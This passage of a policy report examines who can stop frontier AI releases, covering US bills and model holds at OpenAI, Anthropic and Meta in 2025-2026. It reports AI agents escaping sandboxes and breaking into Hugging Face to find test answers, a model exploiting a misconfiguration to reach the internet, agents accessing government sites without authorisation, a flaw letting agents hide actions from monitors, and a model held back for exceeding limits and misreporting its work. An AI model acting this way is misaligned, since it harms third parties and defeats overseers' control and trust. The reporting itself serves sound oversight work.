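The United States has no equivalent law, but its government has stopped models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the government can already take a model down first and argue about it later, "except in a terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer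 a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of a federal AI law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check their compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. That would be California's approach with stronger enforcement. The two representatives also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted another bill.

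Anthropic circulated a rival text, which Politico obtained in October. As Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes it, the process would run as follows:

1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess developers and their models. The developers may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent danger reports it to the department within 72 hours.
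3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides. No other federal agency or official may halt the model's development, deployment or internal use.

The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or severe injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

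Critics thought this threshold was too high. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken it directly from California law. SB 53 does use the same numbers, but to define the risks that a developer must plan for, including disasters that are unlikely or years away. Anthropic's draft would have required the government to show that such a disaster was imminent before it could act. Mowshowitz noted that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have fallen below the threshold, since it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage.

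The second dispute is over speed. Cimino compared the proposed court order to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers, and said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He also objected that the developer would choose the evaluator the government relied on for information. Cimino partly agreed, writing that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", and said Anthropic was considering how to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

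Mowshowitz acknowledged one advantage of the draft, that a court could halt a model's internal use as well as its release. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

By October, eight states that were suing OpenAI had asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. If a court granted it, a judge would be making a decision that OpenAI's committee could have made itself.

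### What Amodei asked for in November

Amodei's November essay went considerably further than the draft bill his company had circulated weeks earlier. He proposed five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the testing and auditing principle as allowing regulators to block a release, a training run or an internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Unacceptable risk is a much lower bar than an imminent threat to more than 50 lives, and the summary does not mention a judge.

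Under the fifth principle, the law would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposed no values for them. The rule resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. A law that applied to every American developer would answer much of Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, which is a reason to take Amodei's change of emphasis seriously.

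He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The draft bill would have overridden some state laws, a position the essay partly reverses. Amodei now wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agreed with both positions, but he doubted that the risk reports and audits would constrain companies, because he could not see how a law could specify a report that a determined company could not easily game.

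None of the five principles would require a company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer or a safety committee. Amodei would address weak internal checks by bringing in outside evaluators, licensed testers or a regulator, and he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". That view is reasonable, but a regulator would need time to act on what it learned, and in the days before a launch the company's own people would still know most about the model. With little added burden, a law could also require each developer to name the person whose refusal stops a release.

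### Where each measure stood in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Who must be able to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary, but a way to comply with duties that the Commission can enforce | Whoever the company chooses to judge the risk acceptable |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Nobody, unless the company's own framework provides for it |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nobody specified; it relies on a published framework |
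| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits begin in 2028 | The audits themselves do not stop a release |
| White House accord | Signed, but unenforceable | Nobody; a board committee oversees |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | The federal government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated to congressional offices | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Amodei's five principles | An outline for legislation | Regulators |

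The federal proposals are unlikely to change soon. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. The measures Amodei backed that had a real chance of passing before the end of 2026 were restrictions on AI chip exports, which lawmakers were negotiating to include in a defence bill.

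## Releases and training runs held back in 2025 and 2026

No law in force requires a developer to have someone who can stop a release, but developers have held models back anyway. Between July 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta put off releases, paused training or shut down tests at least eleven times, counting overlapping pauses separately. Seven of the eleven were at OpenAI. The company has publicly explained most of those, some at length, but has not said that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ordered any of them.

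### A delayed open-weight model

On 11 July 2025, a week before OpenAI planned to publish an open-weight model, Sam Altman announced on X that the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and Altman added that once people have copies, the developer can't take them back. OpenAI published the model, in two sizes, on 5 August.

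Before the launch, OpenAI staff retrained the larger version to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that advises OpenAI's leadership, concluded that even the retrained version did not reach the company's High danger threshold, according to the model card published with the release.

Altman did not mention the SSC. In May 2026, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay. The hold on the open-weight model is the only one of OpenAI's seven that came before then, so one of those requests may have concerned it. But the committee could equally have asked to delay launches that OpenAI had never announced, which outsiders would not have noticed.

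### Stopping the tests after the Hugging Face break-in

Most of the 2026 holds at OpenAI followed a cybersecurity test that went wrong. In July, the company was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when AI agents running on the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, and a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, which did most of the damage.

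Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, on-call staff investigated suspicious activity linked to the same test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand the significance of what the agents were doing.

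OpenAI reacted much faster to another alert on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later and had blocked all new ones by the next day. By 25 July the company had ended all training and use of the research prototype and of models derived from it. OpenAI says it also paused every run on its research computers in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided case by case which work could resume.

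The SSC almost certainly didn't order the first of these steps, because responders took them before OpenAI had connected the alert with Hugging Face. The teams handling the response reported regularly to executive leadership. In the post that disclosed the incident on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a review that the SSC would oversee. It also wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls, which were slowing research. Three days later, a spokesperson told reporters about the committee's oversight, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

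These briefings are the clearest sign of the SSC's involvement in any of the eleven holds. The committee heard about the incident within two days of the alert, much sooner than a quarterly board meeting would ordinarily have allowed. But the company briefed it on controls that were already going into place, rather than controls the committee had ordered.

On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI revealed in a post on the safety of models that work on long tasks that it had also paused an internal deployment. Outsiders rarely learn of such a pause unless the company tells them, because customers never had the model.

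### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. For two weeks after the incident, it stopped RL training on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research systems and tested them against attack. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

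The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also discussed the new safeguards with reporters. Both men are executives, and neither the company's post nor these accounts mention a decision by the committee or the board.

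OpenAI wrote that it had wanted time to meet higher standards, as upcoming models called for an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework. It did not claim that a written rule had required this pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, thought the pause was a positive sign. She argued that pacing AI development means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

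A company that slows down by choice can rely on its executives, but one that has to be made to slow down needs someone who can overrule them. No public account of the August pause describes anyone overruling the executives.

### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

The hold on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's next flagship model, is the most clearly tied to a written policy. On the night of 6 August the company concluded from its own tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra's cybersecurity abilities were Critical, the higher of its framework's two danger levels. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

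OpenAI paused only part of the work. Astra activities that met the new rules could continue, though on 18 August many were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment work.

Altman announced the delay himself, writing that OpenAI needed "a little longer to do this safely" (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of its plans voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so the government does not seem to have ordered the delay.

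OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August. Four days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed the model as Critical and announced that the safeguards were now good enough for release. It published test results in support:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a simulated test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

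OpenAI ran both tests itself. They are relevant evidence, particularly the second, which modelled the failure behind the Hugging Face break-in. The company also warned that some smaller training runs remained on hold.

The release began on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced the hold. Outsiders cannot tell how much of those 27 days was delay, because OpenAI had not published a launch date. Altman's phrase "a little longer" implies that an internal plan had slipped, perhaps by a few days or a month.

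OpenAI's 1 September post repeatedly cites the Preparedness Framework but attributes the decisions to "we". If the company followed the framework as written, leadership decided before the SSC became involved, unless the SSC stepped in earlier.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error during training to gain limited access to the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then paused RL training and internal use of its frontier models, which stopped more of its work than a delayed launch would.

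News reports disagree about what prompted the pause. Beaumont's Associated Press article, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, placed the pause after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorisation. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attributed the pause to the model that reached the internet.

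Reuters' account fits the dates better. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the network incident and several days before the disclosure about government websites. The Associated Press probably gave the events in the order the public learned of them.

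OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. To test the safeguards, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and concluded that agents no longer had an easy way to reach the internet while hiding what they were doing.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier, so outside evaluators had no public opportunity to object before the restart. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, reported vulnerabilities they had found in an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they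 had not verified the fixes.

Whoever approves a restart has as much influence over a pause as the person who orders it. In the August technical report, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity after a misalignment incident, and who may approve restarting it. Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune reported who approved the restart in October.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

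During the September pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within users' limits and accurately reporting its work to them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Jain as describing a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

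Beaumont reported that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. If so, the staff who knew the model best gave the warning, and someone with authority over the release agreed with them. Jain did not identify that person in the statement as the two outlets quoted it.

The hold was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the model as one the company had held back. In the same post, OpenAI said that staff "may" review such decisions with the Safety Advisory Group and that the SSC oversees them. This is the closest the company has come to connecting the committee with GPT-6.1 Astra, but "may" allows for decisions that never went to the advisory group, and the SSC could oversee a decision by reading about it afterwards.

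The committee's power to halt a release that OpenAI's thresholds would allow would have suited this case, because Jain's objection was about the model's behavior, not whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

Outside scientists welcomed the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that people needed a way to find out how the company made such decisions, and that such decisions should not depend only on a voluntary process. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what staying within scope means. Without a definition, outsiders cannot check whether a later version meets the standard that this one missed.

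### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview for longer than OpenAI held back Astra. It first had models of this class in February 2026 and gave them to a limited group of partners for cyberdefence. It did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Dario Amodei gave this account in a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, which Mowshowitz reprinted. He wrote that a general release would have been much more profitable and that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

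Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples of commercial sacrifice, including this one, came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several of them Anthropic had little choice, for reasons the public could not always see. The delay is still good evidence that Anthropic's management will give up revenue for safety. It is much weaker evidence about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic attributed the decision to reasons outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Amodei did not mention the RSO when he explained it. The commitments to delay in the policy's Appendix A did not apply either.

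US export controls forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and one other model from 12 June to 1 July, so the suspension shows little about who inside Anthropic can stop a release.

In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they had not escaped their environment. The testing setup had mistakenly given them internet access, Axios reported. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of this misconfiguration rather than of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Calvin's list of criticisms. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The cause of such an incident affects how long a hold should last, because a company can correct a network setting in days, but changing a model's goals may take new training.

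Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier RL training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In a Risk Report published at about the same time, on 14 August, it concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described in the report. Amodei and the RSO judge each Risk Report, so the RSO's clearest decision under the Responsible Scaling Policy that summer was not to pause.

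Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. Fiegerman reported that a few weeks earlier, Meta had disclosed that one of its recently released models had got into a third party's computer system, though it isn't clear whether this caused the delay. Under Meta's framework, the decision to delay would have belonged to the Chief AI Officer or possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk. Zuckerberg's remark suggests that he at least approved of it.

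### Who appears in the record

A dash means that the public accounts leave the point open.

| What was held back | Dates | Who announced it | Policy cited | Sign of the SSC, the RSO or a board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: open-weight model | 11 July to 5 August 2025 | Altman | None | Possibly one of the SSC's two formal requests |
| OpenAI: an internal deployment | Disclosed 20 July 2026 | The company | — | — |
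| OpenAI: cyber tests and a research prototype | From 19 July 2026 | The company | None for the first shutdowns | SSC briefed on the new controls |
| OpenAI: RL training | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August 2026 | The company and Altman | New rules beyond the Preparedness Framework | None |
| OpenAI: work on Astra and its release | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | The company and Altman | Preparedness Framework | None |
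| OpenAI: training and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | The company | — | None |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September 2026; still held on 18 November | Jain | None at first | SSC oversees such decisions in general |
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos-class models | February to June 2026 | The company | None; reasons outside its policy | None |
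| Anthropic: Fable 5 and another model | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | — | US export controls | None; the government's restrictions forced it |
| Anthropic: external cyber tests and riskier RL environments | Several weeks after July 2026 | The company | — | — |
| Meta: Muse | 2026 | Zuckerberg | — | — |

Companies can hold models back, and did so even when it hurt them. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, and Anthropic gave up part of its lead. Every individual who spoke for a company was an executive or a senior manager. Only the suspension of Fable 5 has a clear decision-maker, the government.

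### Why OpenAI has not mentioned a decision by its committee

OpenAI's silence has at least three plausible explanations, and the right one may differ from one hold to another.

The committee may have acted on Astra confidentially. Kolter has declined to say whether the committee ever halted a release, and its two formal requests became public only in court. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that the committee did nothing.

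But in July, when OpenAI wanted to reassure people about the Hugging Face investigation, it mentioned the SSC's oversight almost immediately. Less than three weeks later, it announced the Astra hold without mentioning the committee. If the committee had asked for that hold, OpenAI would have had a good reason to say so, because the request would have shown the attorneys general that the safeguard they had negotiated was working. But saying so would also have meant admitting that executives had needed to be told to wait.

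Another possibility is that management acted first because the committee existed. An executive who expects the committee to refuse a launch at its final review has little reason to propose it, so the committee can influence a decision without making one. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely example. OpenAI's researchers objected to it, and management would have had to defend to the committee a model that exceeded its instructions, two months after other OpenAI models had broken into another company. Withdrawing it first would have been easier and would have looked better.

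This explanation is hard to test because the public record would look the same if the committee had no influence. The other companies provide a rough comparison. Anthropic held back Mythos and Meta delayed Muse, although neither company's framework gives a board committee the power to halt a release. Executives can evidently decide to wait without such a committee. OpenAI says its committee could delay releases from September 2024, but six of the seven holds came within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in explains that cluster better than the committee does, although executives may have paid more attention to the committee once it was overseeing an investigation.

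The remaining explanation is that the committee played no part in the decisions. Management had its own reasons to slow down. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in would have been very damaging. It was also losing safety staff. Axios listed the departures of the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and three other people who had led safety or ethics work. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. He thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but expected market pressure to help determine how long it lasted.

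OpenAI's plan to clarify who can pause work also fits this explanation, because the company would have had less to clarify if the SSC had been in charge of the pauses. The agreements with the attorneys general expressly cover halting a release, but most of the 2026 holds concerned training, testing or internal use, where the committee's authority is less certain. OpenAI could have believed in good faith that its managers had the authority to make those decisions.

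Still, OpenAI briefed the committee in July and promised to share the results of the investigation with it. The evidence best supports a modest role for the committee. Staff stopped the tests in July, executives probably decided on the training pauses and the Astra hold, and the committee was kept informed of at least some of this. All three explanations remain open for GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What would settle it

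The dates in OpenAI's internal records would be more useful than another statement of support for the committee. If the SSC's minutes contained a request to delay Astra dated 5 August, for example, the committee would have acted before the company's announcement on 7 August, and the confidential explanation would be right. If the minutes instead showed that the committee was first briefed on Astra on 10 August, management would have made the decision without it.

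An investigator could not establish from minutes alone that management withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because it expected the committee to refuse approval. That would require the committee's calendar and the messages executives exchanged before the withdrawal. A final review scheduled for early October, together with an email warning that the committee would never approve the model, would be strong evidence. If nobody had mentioned the committee in weeks of discussion, it probably had little influence on the decision.

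A lawsuit may make some of these records public. In November California sued OpenAI over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He accused the company of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI would have reason to respond with evidence that its committee had intervened, and Bonta to ask for evidence that it had not. If the case settles early, that evidence may not become public.

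The four outside organisations that OpenAI has admitted to its laboratories could also find part of the answer. One of them, Apollo Research, will see some unreleased models and also records of interventions, which could show whether a responder, an executive or nobody stopped a particular run. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* defines the work as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so an assessor could finish it without asking who had the authority to stop a release.

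The equivalent evidence for Anthropic would be the RSO's written approvals. The policy requires the RSO to approve relevant deployment decisions, so a record should exist for the limited release of Mythos Preview in April and its wider release in June. If the April record showed that the RSO had refused general access until the cyber safeguards improved, it would be the first known case of an RSO holding back a release. The European Commission's AI Office could ask to see that record under the code of practice.

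## Cases where the review was skipped or overruled

In a handful of cases since 2022, insiders or critics have accused a company of going ahead with a release without its formal review, or against advice. Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from former executives, directors and employees, several of whom testified in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman in spring 2026. They were under oath, but Musk owns a competitor, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that his lawyers used some of their testimony to attack Altman's credibility. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The dispute was about OpenAI's turn away from its origins as a charity, so the verdict did not settle whether the company had skipped safety reviews.

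### Reviewers who did not know

Before OpenAI had its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its lead investor, which builds OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the board's procedures, which the two companies set up in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or deployed further downstream. Microsoft wrote that several models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process.

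Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, said in a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

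Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this at the time, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. The claim about a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 document, which dates the joint board's procedures to 2021. In an earlier statement to Semafor, Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", which doesn't rule out a later switch to GPT-4.

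Two other accounts support Kokotajlo's. AIChief reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in the Musk case that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the joint board evaluated it. She didn't think the model was a significant risk, but she objected to the precedent. Her testimony wasn't one-sided, since she also gave OpenAI's lawyers her speculative opinion that the company's approach to safety was better than that at Musk's xAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports the unapproved test. All three accounts come from OpenAI's side of the partnership and may be based on the same internal reports, but the test probably happened much as they describe.

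The joint board formally had to approve releases, but this safeguard failed because Microsoft apparently already had the model and could release it to users without anyone else's help. How well an approval requirement works depends on the control over who can run the model.

According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Altman did not tell OpenAI's own directors about the Indian test. In the winter of 2022 he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. This is a rare sign that the joint board withheld approval, though it may not have reached the other two yet. The article doesn't establish whether OpenAI released the other two anyway.

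Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. There is no evidence that OpenAI had a rule requiring it to consult the directors. If there was no such rule, the launch broke no procedure, but the board could not have delayed a release it had not been told about.

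### A claimed exemption and a disputed rule

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the joint safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The article doesn't name the model, but the episode matches an earlier reported dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023.

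Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman claimed an exemption the lawyers had not given. It is much weaker evidence that the model was released without review, since Harrison Dupré's account doesn't establish whether it eventually went to the board. The episode also shows a flaw that could easily be fixed by allowing only the reviewing body to exempt a model from review, and only in writing. A chief executive's claim that the lawyers had agreed would then not exempt the model.

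OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as its first model to reach the High danger threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the threshold. Its published Preparedness Framework forbids releasing a High model without safeguards, and OpenAI did add some. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists automated monitors that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, and training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests.

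Those measures protect against users who want to do harm. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were required only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company had clarified this in the system card published with the model. It judged from indirect tests and expert opinion, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

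OpenAI did review the model, but its critics say it applied a looser rule than the one it had published. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

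OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. When it couldn't rule out dangerous cyber ability, it applied safeguards, but it relied on its best guess about autonomy and left out safeguards for it. The second choice may have been right about this model, but it is harder to defend as cautious.

Whether it was also illegal is unresolved. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

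The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internally deployed model seemed to have met the framework's criteria for Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the framework, partly because the model had operated independently. The break-in involved a different model, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI again decided what its own thresholds meant, while outsiders could argue only from the published text.

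Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy then required an extra analysis of misalignment risks for any model that could automate enough AI research to cross a threshold. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do when it launched the previous model. Publishing a report takes less work than adding safeguards, so the comparison slightly favours Anthropic, but the company did not wait to settle the threshold question before taking the extra precaution.

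### Too little time for tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, two weeks before it created the SSC. A company representative acknowledged that time for testing was tight, according to an account in the Sun Journal. In April, he and OpenAI's leaders, including Murati, had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. In the weeks before the launch, the team held dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it had the final model. It also booked human testers in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the new Safety Advisory Group.

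OpenAI did not skip the review. Days after the launch, it said the group already made recommendations "ahead of deployment", according to a letter to Altman from Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress. The schedule limited the chance to follow up an unclear result. A plainly alarming test result would have triggered the fallback, but one that needed another two weeks of work would have run into the launch date.

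The fallback was a sensible idea. Executives accept "launch the older version" more readily than "cancel the launch", so a reviewer with that option can object more easily. But the fallback left the launch date in place, so nobody at OpenAI had to decide whether the launch could wait, which is the decision a power to delay is meant to force.

Anthropic's lapses in the first year of its policy were smaller, and Anthropic reported them itself. It said that finishing one round of tests three days late gave its teams time to draw out more of the models' abilities, which improved the results. A delay is less worrying than a badly run test, as long as no model is released in the meantime, and Anthropic did not report any such release.

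Another lapse resembles OpenAI's dispute over wording. Anthropic's policy named placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy, and the company replaced them with tasks it considered better. It later conceded that the policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring it to change the text first. In a third case, the policy called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but the tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin. Anthropic said it did not know how to predict such a margin with confidence, and relied on rough estimates instead.

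### Overruled

No public case shows a company releasing a model after a body with the power to stop it had refused. The nearest is a warning that Microsoft did not follow. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI told Microsoft that it was risky to put an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing too early, because it might take time to reduce inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead, and the chatbot soon became notorious for disturbing conversations with users. If Shaw was right that reviewers had approved the launch, their formal approval prevailed over OpenAI's informal objection.

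Altman's dismissal in November 2023 was a contest between formal and practical power. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company, and it removed him as chief executive on the grounds that he "was not consistently candid" with the directors. An independent review later identified a breakdown in trust, which was partly about safety, since the DeepLearning.AI article lists the three enhancements and the Indian test among the reasons for the directors' distrust.

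Fortune (2023) reported that the board controlled the nonprofit, but OpenAI had moved nearly all its staff into a for-profit business. Microsoft supplied the computing power the business ran on. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any employees who left, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Hundreds of employees then signed a letter demanding Altman's return, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to remove him.

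Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, wanted Altman to stay, although she had told directors of her own doubts about him. She pressed them for a fuller justification than they had given. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she feared researchers would leave for competitors. GZERO Media recounts that the board gave way within days.

### What carries over to a committee or an officer

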